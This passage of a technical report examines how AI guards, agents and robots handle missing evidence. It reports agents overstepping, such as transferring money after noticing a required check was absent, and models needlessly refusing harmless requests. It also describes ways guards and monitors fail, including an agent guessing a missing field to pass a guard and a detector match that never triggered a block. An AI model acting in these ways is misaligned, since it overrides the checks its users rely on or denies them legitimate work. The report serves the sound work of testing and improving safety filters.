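| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78% | 57% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77% | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 69% | 50% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18% | 5% | 52% |

The models had the most trouble with local closure. Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models never closed a predicate that should have stayed open, but they often answered "unknown" about a predicate that the prompt had declared complete. Mistral Small and Llama Scout made both kinds of mistake. Llama Maverick scored nearly perfectly, so the items themselves are probably not confusing.

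Accuracy also depended on temperature, a sampling setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall accuracy by only three points, but its score on the 192 scenarios fell from 77% to 61%. A team that monitors only overall accuracy could miss that drop.

#### Asking, combining sources and handling updates

Three further tests are closer to an agent's work. In the first, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. In the second, it has two sources, one complete for certain predicates and the other only partial, and must say which source supports its answer. The third has 100 conversations in which the list of complete predicates starts empty, then covers everything, then shrinks. In half of the conversations, the shorter list still covers the fact in question, so an answer of "false" should not change.

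| Model | Asked when it should have denied | Treated a complete source as incomplete | Treated an incomplete source as complete | Dropped a "false" that still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23% | 29% | 0% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | 5% | 30% | 18% |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 77% | 8% | 79% |
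| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 71% | 3% | 97% |

Most of the errors came from unnecessary doubt. The models asked for information when the record already justified a denial, or stopped relying on a record that was still complete. The main exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which in 30% of the relevant cases concluded that a fact was false because a partial source didn't mention it.

A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong source. Mistral Medium gave the right truth value for 92% of the two-source items, but it also named the right source and treated the missing fact correctly for only 79%. A reviewer who relied on its explanations would sometimes look for the evidence in the wrong place.

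#### What the benchmark leaves untested

ClosureBench's rules never have "not" among their conditions, so a missing fact can never lead to an approval. The benchmark therefore leaves out the dangerous incident-note version of the Service F rule. DeepSeek V4 Flash's mistake about partial sources leads to a denied request in ClosureBench, but under the incident-note rule it would put the service into production.

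Belardinelli and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results are not direct evidence about the strongest current systems. They tested no dedicated guard models either. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the six models tested, and then trained it separately as a classifier. Nobody has measured whether it has the same weakness.

The items also come from templates, and each prompt states which predicates are complete. A deployed agent usually has to find that out for itself.

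### Agents that have to notice the gap themselves

When nobody states the rule, agents make the opposite error and act too readily. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single respect, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two records that disagree.

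Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly but only 59.1% of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Agents did worst with conflicting evidence, getting both halves right in an average of 28% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested on both benchmarks. In ClosureBench's main test, it recognised every fact that local closure left unknown. In AgentAbstain, when it could do the first task of a pair, it correctly held back on the second only 42% of the time. The benchmarks' tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that ClosureBench's prompt explains how to treat missing facts and offers "unknown" as an answer, whereas an agent in AgentAbstain has to notice a problem while trying to finish a job.

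Models often failed even when they noticed the problem. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned evidence of it. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then transferred $500 anyway.

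The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something. They refused or asked in 63% of such tasks and in 62% of tasks that only required a report. A designer therefore can't count on an agent to slow down before an irreversible step. But a guard that reads the same tool results might catch many of these failures, because those results contained the evidence.

Studies of clarifying questions point the same way:

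- *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing details and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, they were on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions.
- *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with an unreadable placeholder. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an ordinary action in 37% of responses in a simulated science laboratory, 81% in a simulated household and 95% in a simulated shop. Some responses from the models in the study acknowledged that the task was missing and went ahead regardless.
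- *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested newer models with simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases.

Explicit instructions had far more effect than gaps in the request on whether agents asked the user. On tasks that changed something, agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act.

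Asking did not reliably fix the problem, though. When the agent asked about an omitted requirement, it went on to meet that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks but only 10 of 33 on information tasks. The simulated users limited what the agent could learn by asking, and real users may be more or less helpful.

### A guard that may answer "cannot tell"

The most direct remedy is to give the guard a third option besides passing or blocking a tool call. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guard intercepts each call and can also return corrective feedback, such as a message that the parameter `user_id` is missing. The agent then revises its plan and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the guard blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

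This design can handle requests that no rule covers, and the agent learns from the feedback what to look for. But the guard has to detect that something is missing. If it runs on a general language model, the studies above suggest that it will ask unnecessary questions when its instructions stress completeness and miss gaps when they don't. Retries are also risky, because an agent that learns `user_id` is missing can satisfy the guard by guessing one.

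A third label must also have the right meaning. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind the Qwen3Guard models, added "controversial" to "safe" and "unsafe" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy applied. To find examples, the team trained stricter and looser models and applied the new label where the models' classifications differed. Users can choose to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

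The "controversial" label captures differences between policies well. On the ToxicChat test set, the largest model's F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms, was 69 in strict mode and 83 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, it was 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. But the label does not indicate that facts are missing. A strict and a loose model would probably agree that "deploy Service F" is harmless text, so the label would not appear when a filter needs a warning about missing facts.

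### Rules that demand named evidence

A designer can list the evidence each tool call needs and hold the call until that evidence arrives. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes checks of this kind. If a required field is empty, the agent names that field, asks only for what it needs and restates what it will do with the answer. If the agent can't tell whether its previous action worked, it runs one limited check before it continues. According to the paper, filling the gap with a default value would amount to deciding for the user.

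These checks work the same way on every call and don't rely on the model's sense of what is risky, but they are limited by the tool's definition. If the deployment tool requires only a service name, a call without any information about incidents counts as complete. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) addresses this by extending a tool with arguments that the policy check needs. For example, the deployment tool could require the reference number of a recent search for incident notes.

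If the agent can write the extra argument itself, as in `incident_notes: none`, the rule confirms only that the agent filled in the field. A reference number for the search is better because the filter can look up the result directly.

Some requirements can't be checked against a recorded field. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can enforce a daily limit per recipient, or stop all messages after the user withdraws access, because both depend on recorded data. But a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients needs a classifier to decide whether a message contains personal information, and the rule can fail whenever the classifier misses some.

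### A model that collects facts for a rule engine

The household-robot checker divides the work differently: a model describes the scene and a separate program applies the rules. For Service F, the model or its search tool might submit this record:

```
query:     incident notes for Service F
result:    no entry found
source:    incident register
searched:  14:05
```

The record describes a search but includes no conclusion from it. The rule engine checks whether anyone has declared the register complete for incident notes at 14:05. If so, it concludes that there is no incident note. If not, the fact stays unknown and the deployment waits. The language model never has to apply a closure assumption, so the mistakes that ClosureBench measures can't affect that step. The engine also returns the same decision for the same facts, which makes it much easier to review than a guard's free judgement.

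The weak point is now the step where the model passes its findings to the engine. A model might search the wrong register, misspell the service's name or summarise "no entry found" as "no incident", which falsely presents an unknown as a fact before the engine receives it. Designers can reduce the risk by having the search tool write the record directly, so that the model chooses what to look up but can't reword the result. The engine also can't detect dangers that its rules don't cover, though a guard model reading the same request might recognise them.

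Belardinelli and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with language models working alone, so the argument for it is based mainly on how its parts work.

### Guards trained on consequences

The designs so far need someone to name a hazard category or a piece of evidence. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues instead trained guards on what happened after an agent acted. In simulated driving and online shopping, the guards learned to predict how close the agent would come to a failure, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and to substitute a safer action. Designers then don't have to label a hazard, as long as it leads to a failure they have defined and can simulate.

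This guard still works from a text description of the world. For simplicity, Pandya and colleagues assume in their mathematics that each description matches a single true state. They give the stricter condition in a footnote, which says that if a description fits several states, none of them may be a failure. A sound guard must meet this condition, but their simplified version does not enforce it.

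Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, used the consequences of an agent's choices to train a controller that decides when the agent should ask, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. They saved 1,036 decision points from simulated tasks and tried every available option from each point. The controller raised one small model's benchmark score by at most 0.0575.

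Their data also suggest that asking one question does little to make an agent careful afterwards. When the researchers forced an agent to ask first and then let it continue freely, it took an irreversible action without the required authorisation in 4.3% of runs. When they forced it to commit at once, the figure was 3.7%. The figures come from different sets of decision points, so they don't show that asking makes unauthorised actions more likely, but they are a reason to check later tool calls as strictly as the first.

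## Choosing a response when the answer is unknown

A filter that returns "unknown" still has to handle the pending action. It can allow or block the action, but other responses often have smaller downsides than either. These responses are also actions that can do harm, so each needs its own conditions for use.

### Six responses and what they need

| Response | Example | What makes it safe |
|---|---|---|
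| Look again | The bus driver opens the window and listens | A source that the original fault does not affect, and time to use it |
| Ask a person | An engineer looks for open incidents before Service F deploys | Someone who can get the missing evidence and answer in time, and a safe way to wait |
| Slow down | A car creeps towards a blind bend | Lower speed reduces the harm or gives new evidence time to arrive |
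| Allow a limited or reversible version | Service F goes to 1% of customers first | A limit that holds even if the hazard is real, or an undo that someone has tested |
| Hand over | The car's software passes control to a driver | A recipient who is alert, knows the situation and has time to act |
| Stop | The car parks at the kerb | A state in which nobody comes to harm while the system waits |

Uber's test car relied on handing control to its driver, who was looking at her phone. A second look also helps little if it uses the same camera in the same fog.

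Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing, as it is for a bus on railway tracks. Designers easily forget to check whether stopping is safe because it seems to be the absence of an action. Even a harmless stop affects other people. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes an airport robot that halted in the middle of some pedestrians' path. They couldn't tell whether to wait or go, so they walked around it on both sides, and the robot then moved into the new path of a mother and child.

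### The expected-cost rule

If a designer can put a price on each outcome, the filter can choose the response with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that deploying Service F with an unresolved incident does $50,000 of harm, and that stopping a harmless deployment wastes $10 of an engineer's time. A human check costs $6 and catches 90% of hazards. With *r* as the risk after the detector's silence and *H* as the harm, the expected costs are:

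- **Allow:** *r* × *H*
- **Ask:** $6 + 0.1 × *r* × *H*
- **Stop:** (1 − *r*) × $10

This assumes that the person never blocks a harmless deployment and that stopping a hazardous one costs nothing. For the three detectors whose silence left risks of 1.05, 5.3 and 10 in 10,000, the costs are:

| Risk after silence | Allow | Ask | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 in 10,000 | $5.25 | $6.53 | $10.00 | Allow |
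| 5.3 in 10,000 | $26.50 | $8.65 | $9.99 | Ask |
| 10 in 10,000 | $50.00 | $11.00 | $9.99 | Stop |

With these prices, allowing is cheapest while the expected harm (*r* × *H*) is below about $6.67, and stopping is cheapest above about $40. The answers therefore move with the harm figure:

| Harm | Risk 1.05 in 10,000 | Risk 5.3 in 10,000 | Risk 10 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
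| $20,000 | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| $50,000 | Allow | Ask | Stop |
| $100,000 | Ask | Stop | Stop |
| $500,000 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Some of these answers are more sensitive to the harm estimate than others. At the lowest risk, raising the estimate from $50,000 to $64,000 changes "allow" to "ask". At the middle risk, "ask" stays cheapest for any harm between about $13,000 and $75,000.

A limited version can have a lower expected cost than all three responses. Suppose that a trial release to 1% of customers costs $2, caps the harm at $500 and reveals 90% of faults before the full release. At a risk of 10 in 10,000, the trial costs $2 plus $0.50 of expected harm, and the faults it misses add $5 of expected harm in the full release. The total of $7.50 is less than the cost of stopping.

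### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation needs a prior, and often nobody has a good one. Take the detector that misses 10% of hazards, and suppose the share of hazardous deployments could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Allowing is the best choice at the low end, where it costs $0.53, but stopping is best at the high end, where allowing costs $53. One way to choose is to compare the most that each response could cost beyond the best choice. This is about $43 for allowing, $9.50 for stopping and $5.50 for asking, so asking is a reasonable choice until there is a better estimate. This method still needs a range for the prior, and there is none for a kind of hazard that nobody has thought of.

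Averages are also a poor guide when the harm is catastrophic or permanent. In the running example of a million actions, the best detector doesn't flag 100 hazardous ones. The rule allows all 100 because the harm they cause, $5 million, is less than the cost of stopping every action the detector doesn't flag, about $9.5 million. A company might accept that tradeoff for 100 service outages, but not for 100 deaths. And if a single failure would bankrupt the company, it wouldn't survive to benefit from a lower average loss.

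Designers can instead set a limit on the risk of catastrophe and choose the cheapest response that meets it. If the limit is 1 in a million per action, a risk of 1.05 in 10,000 is too high. A human check that catches 90% of hazards lowers the risk to 1.05 in 100,000, which is still over the limit, so the filter has to stop or find better evidence. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) trains a robot using conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For Service F at the lowest risk, the average loss from allowing is $5.25, but the average over the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes is $50,000.

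A limit doesn't help if every response, including stopping, carries some risk of catastrophe. The rule then needs a separate estimate of the harm stopping can do, instead of the flat $10.

### Robots that freeze

A planner that requires too much evidence of safety can keep a robot from moving efficiently through a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the robot's surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

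A robot can freeze partly because it is uncertain where people will go. The area where each person might be grows with every step the planner looks ahead, until these areas cover the whole room. But Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where everyone is heading. People who walk shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot has to go around them, although they would have made room if it had approached. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

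Trautman's answer was to predict how people and the robot would adjust to each other. He tested it in 488 runs in a university dining hall. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. Despite its caution, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one.

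However, the cooperative planner depends on people giving way. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had 80 people build block towers while a robot moved among them in a confined space. The participants often did not return the robot's cooperation, and the cooperative prediction model did no better than simpler ones. When the robot moved more efficiently, it often made people less efficient and less comfortable.

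People may also take advantage of a vehicle that always yields. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested one that sometimes kept going. It weighed the time lost by yielding against a collision, which it treated as equivalent to 100 seconds of delay. The 27 volunteers behaved as though a collision were only as bad as a 3-second delay. This is weak evidence about behaviour on real roads, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and an operator could cut its power. The approach also keeps a small chance of not yielding, which is hard to accept in a safety filter. Soni and Fox suggest that the vehicle could come uncomfortably close to pedestrians instead of threatening a collision.

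Other designs stay cautious but give the robot more ways to respond. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicted where a robot was likely to freeze and steered it around those areas, which cut freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenes.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, separated planning from checking:

1. The planner treats safety margins around people as preferences, so it can still produce a plan in a dense crowd.
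2. A separate check tests the whole plan against the full margins.
3. If the plan fails, the same check tests a set of fallbacks, such as holding, slowing down and braking.
4. If nothing passes, the robot brakes and records that no action met the test.

The last step means that the robot never counts braking as safe merely because it is braking. It also allows a more honest guarantee. Over a long run, the share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone is at most:

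target error rate + share of steps with an untracked person + share of steps with no certified action

A further term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The bound includes the cases where the filter had no good answer, but counting the people the robot failed to track would require another source of information.

In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people, the robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs, with collisions in at most 10%. Another planner that treated similar margins as strict limits took 102 seconds to cross one crowd, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal within the time allowed. In some settings, a planner that only reacted to people collided in every run. Each setting had ten runs, so one run with a collision changes the collision rate by ten percentage points.

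### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was smaller.

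According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

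Requesting help from a person is sensible when one car is uncertain, but the power cut made many cars uncertain at once. Suppose ten helpers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. They can handle 500 requests an hour, but if 900 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a new request has to wait an hour. The wait for help therefore depends on how many other cars are requesting it. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car separately.

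Waymo's main fix was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is a good use of shared evidence, because one report about the power supply can resolve part of the same uncertainty for hundreds of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reported that a Waymo manager told a hearing in March 2026 that the company could add remote helpers as demand rose. But the company would not disclose how many remote operators it had per car, or how long its cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether the checks prevented more harm than they caused. Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July, and San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars in emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*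 (2026).

A regulator can also rule out a class of situations in advance. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones. Such an order inconveniences passengers, but it prevents the cars from stalling on freeways.

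### Needless refusal by language models

When a language model or its filter refuses a harmless request, a user may be able to rephrase it, but an automated process often can't. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that one refusal can end a chain of research steps. If a model independently refuses each step 5% of the time, only about 60% of ten-step projects will finish.

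Researchers gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts, which ranged from harmless questions to ones about toxins and dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some refusals were appropriate, so a better measure is the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the dangerous prompts.

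Recent models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on one older test, but 15% to 45% on a newer set designed to provoke needless refusals. Refusals often come from a separate classifier rather than the model itself. On another difficult set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%.

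An average score can hide how much refusals affect results in a particular subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when a tester counted Claude Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's overall score barely changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

The higher scores came from using a limited version instead of refusing. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that this fallback is a far better experience than an outright refusal, and that over 95% of sessions never need it. This is safe only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help, so Anthropic has to assess that model too.

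Refusing can even remove a safeguard. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models screened 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 71 of the 100 toxin stand-ins and 18 of the 100 harmless sequences. A surrounding program that blocks only flagged sequences would let those 71 toxin stand-ins through. The program should therefore treat a refusal as "unknown".

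### Reviewers who stop looking

Asking a person works only while that person pays attention. Alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms that are usually false, is a risk in places like the Washington Metro's control centre. People who approve requests all day can develop a similar habit.

If a reviewer handles 200 requests a day at the middle risk of 5.3 in 10,000, a real hazard will appear about every nine or ten working days. Someone who approved every request unread would miss every hazard and still be right 99.95% of the time.

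At the prices above, asking is never the cheapest response if the reviewer catches less than 60% of hazards. At a catch rate of 50%, asking at the middle risk costs $19.25, almost twice as much as stopping. A designer who wrongly assumes that reviewers catch 90% can make the filter worse by adding a human check. The designer has to measure the real catch rate, for example by adding known hazards to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are.

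Asking reviewers fewer and better questions also helps. Needless questions, which most of the models tested by Belardinelli and colleagues asked, use up a reviewer's attention. Requiring an engineer to enter the result of a search for incidents, rather than just click "approve", makes them look for evidence.

### Block by default or allow by default

Security engineers usually block by default because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, mistaken permissions are harder to notice than mistaken refusals. Blocking also stops an attacker from getting an action through by disabling the detector, although the attacker can still disable the detector to shut down the service.

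The case for allowing by default starts from the harm that a refusal can do. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, points out that a specification containing only prohibitions accepts a system that refuses every useful task. He therefore specifies both what a system must be able to do and what it may do:

required behaviour ⊆ system's behaviour ⊆ permitted behaviour

A filter for driverless cars should include "be able to clear the road for an ambulance" among its required behaviours. The formula requires only that the car can do this, so the designer must add a separate requirement that it does so in time.

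Quick correction can make allowing a deployment much cheaper. Suppose a faulty Service F costs $1,000 a minute. The harm is $50,000 if engineers take 50 minutes to notice and reverse the deployment, but only $2,000 if a monitor does it in two. With the monitor, the expected cost of allowing the deployment is only $2, even at a risk of 10 in 10,000. This works only if the monitor can detect the fault and the reversal undoes the damage.

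| Question | Blocking is better when | Allowing is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the harm? | No, or not in time | Yes, quickly and completely |
| Who notices mistakes? | Only people who were refused | A monitor that detects harm soon after the action |
| Could someone cause the silence on purpose? | Yes | Unlikely |
| What happens during a stop? | People wait safely | People lose protection or urgent help |
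| How often is the answer unknown? | Rarely, and for one action at a time | Often, or for many actions at once |

The same organisation may need to allow some actions by default and refuse others. Suppose a hospital's drug cabinet loses contact with the server that confirms who may open it. If 1 request in 1,000 is improper and does $5,000 of harm, opening the cabinet has an expected cost of $5 per request. If 1 refusal in 200 delays an urgent drug and does $50,000 of harm, keeping it locked has an expected cost of $250. The cabinet should therefore open and record who took what. During the same outage, the hospital's records system should block the deletion of patient files, because deletion can wait until the server is back.

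## Testing a filter by withholding its evidence

A designer who has chosen a response to "unknown" still has to check that the filter gives it when evidence is missing. Ordinary tests rarely show this, because testers usually supply complete data. A better test is to remove the evidence on purpose and record what the filter permits.

### The test procedure

1. List every input the filter relies on, including clocks, settings and stored copies of data. To find inputs that everyone has forgotten, log each file, field and service the filter reads while it handles some ordinary requests.
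2. Start with a complete record that should lead to a permission, and confirm that it does.
3. Change one input so that it shows a hazard, and confirm that the filter now blocks the action.
4. Make the same input absent, then stale, then malformed, then contradictory, leaving the others unchanged.
5. Record any permission that full data could have turned into a denial. Each one is a failure.
6. Repeat this for every input, and then for pairs of inputs.

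The tester has to see at least one permission first, because a filter that blocks everything would pass the rest of the test.

Testers should include silent failures as well as visible errors, because a missing result often looks like a successful one. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes a test program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and replaces the results with empty or incomplete ones that are still marked as successful.

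Testers should also check which actions were completed, since software can record a block without enforcing it. Ferrando kept a separate ledger of completed actions when testing AgenticRV. In one experiment, an agent needed approval for an incident before sending a report about it. With full evidence, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando withheld the approval records, the monitors also blocked the two safe reports. But when he removed the identifier that linked each approval to its incident, the agent could send a report about one incident using an approval for another. A tester who listed only obvious safety evidence would have left out that identifier.

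### A case with 81 combinations

Suppose the company with the orders database writes a new filter for deletions. It permits a deletion only if all four of its inputs are clear: the database is for development or testing, it has no legal hold, its backup works, and no program has used it for 30 days. A tester can spoil each input in four ways:

| Input | Absent | Stale | Malformed | Contradictory |
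|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment tag | No tag | Tag from before the database went into production | "tset" | "test" and "production" |
| Legal hold | The register does not answer | "No hold", dated last year | The reply breaks off halfway | Two registers disagree |
| Backup | No record of a trial restore | Trial restore from before a major change | Unreadable report | "Passed", with no data restored |
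| Recent use | Empty log | The log ends three weeks ago | Dates in an unknown format | No use logged, but a program is connected |

If the tester groups these faults as "unusable", each input has three states: clear, hazard or unusable. Four inputs then give 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

The tester should write the expected verdicts before running the filter, working from the company's rule rather than the filter's code, which may contain the mistake. For each unusable input, the tester considers every value it might have had. If the rule gives the same verdict for all of those values, that is the expected verdict, and if not, the expected verdict is "unknown".

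| State of the four inputs | Combinations | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All clear | 1 | Permit |
| At least one hazard | 65 | Block |
| No hazard, at least one unusable | 15 | Unknown |

A program can run all 81 quickly. When each test needs a robot or a live service, this order finds the likeliest mistakes first:

| Order | Combination | Number | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All clear | 1 | The filter blocks everything |
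| 2 | One hazard, three clear | 4 | A prohibition fails even with full data |
| 3 | One unusable, three clear | 4 | Missing data count as clear |
| 4 | One hazard, one unusable, two clear | 12 | An error in one check disables another |
| 5 | Two unusable, two clear | 6 | A backup source fails along with the main one |
| 6 | Everything else | 54 | Rarer interactions |

The third group becomes 16 tests if the tester tries all four ways of spoiling each input. The other inputs must be clear in these tests, because a hazard in any of them would make the filter block the deletion anyway and hide the mistake.

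Testing every combination is impractical for larger filters. Ten inputs with six states each (clear, hazard and the four kinds of fault) give about 60 million combinations. Only 1,176 of them have at most two inputs that are not clear, so a tester can still cover each fault alone and every pair of faults.

### Removing evidence from driving models

The same method works for models that interpret camera images. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) pairs each of 20,151 questions about road scenes with two sets of images. One set contains the evidence needed to answer the question. The other lacks part of it, such as the earlier frames that show whether a vehicle is moving, so the model should decline to answer.

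In the main test, five models still answered between 30% and 71% of the questions that lacked evidence. Gemma-4-12B did best, answering 67% of questions correctly with the evidence and declining 69% without it, but it did both for only 44%. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the motion questions correctly with full evidence but handled both versions correctly for only 1% of them, a failure that a test using only complete images would have missed.

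Training on such pairs cut the share of unsupported answers to below 2% for both models the researchers trained, and both became more accurate when the evidence was present. But the training and test questions came from the same dataset, with evidence removed in the same ways, so the result doesn't show that the models would notice a different kind of fault, such as a frozen picture.

An even simpler test is to supply a blank image. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) did this with six small open models in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* and found that the models often still made confident driving recommendations. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, which is much older than today's best models, kept about 95% of its score without any images. These results don't show how the strongest current models behave, but anyone who plans to use one in a filter can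 repeat the test.

### Injecting faults into a simulated car

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see how a system reacts. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a street while five vehicles with right of way approached. In 9,661 runs, they enabled a program that could alter the information passing from the car's perception software to its controller. About 1% of the runs without this program ended in a collision.

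| Injected fault | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected fault |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle goes undetected | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 times |
| Directions are wrong by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

The two worst faults removed vehicles from the controller's input. The controller looked for a period when it predicted the junction would be empty, so a missing vehicle could look like a safe gap.

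The results behind these averages differ widely. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds about sevenfold, whereas rotating them to the left had no detectable effect, probably because of the street's layout. A tester who tried only leftward rotations would have concluded that the car could tolerate a badly aligned sensor.

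Counting only collisions can also miss a problem. Wrong distances did not clearly cause more collisions, but they reduced the car's average gap to the nearest vehicle by about 1.5 metres, from 8.6 metres. Testers should therefore record safety margins too.

The simulation used one junction and a simplified controller, so its odds don't apply to real cars. It is better evidence that the effect of a fault depends on its size, direction and timing, and that testers need to vary all three.

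*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) can help testers choose faults. It provides 94 routines that imitate faults in cameras, laser scanners and radar. They cover hardware, the environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, at four levels of severity. Its tool labels every faulty frame, so testers can measure how long a filter continues to permit movement after a fault begins.

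### When evidence never reaches the decision

A filter can allow a hazard even after its detector finds it. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for checking the output of language models, a detector found a forbidden pattern and returned `is_match=true`, but no code turned that result into a decision to block, so the toolkit allowed the output.

In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) studied this and similar faults using repairs that developers had published. For each repair, Liao made a harmless marker that should trigger the monitor, such as the name of a forbidden tool or a fake password, and put it only on the path that the repair had changed. Liao then ran the versions before and after the repair and checked whether the marker reached the monitor and, where the monitor was supposed to act, whether it did.

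The marker's position is essential because a typical attack prompt might put the same text in several fields, and the monitor could catch it in an old field while missing it in a new one.

Liao counted a case only if it met six conditions:

1. The versions before and after the repair were identifiable.
2. Tests, documentation or other evidence showed that the safety check should have covered this path or an equivalent one.
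3. The marker was predictable and appeared only on the changed path.
4. The old version's monitoring code ran.
5. The old version missed the marker or failed to act on it.
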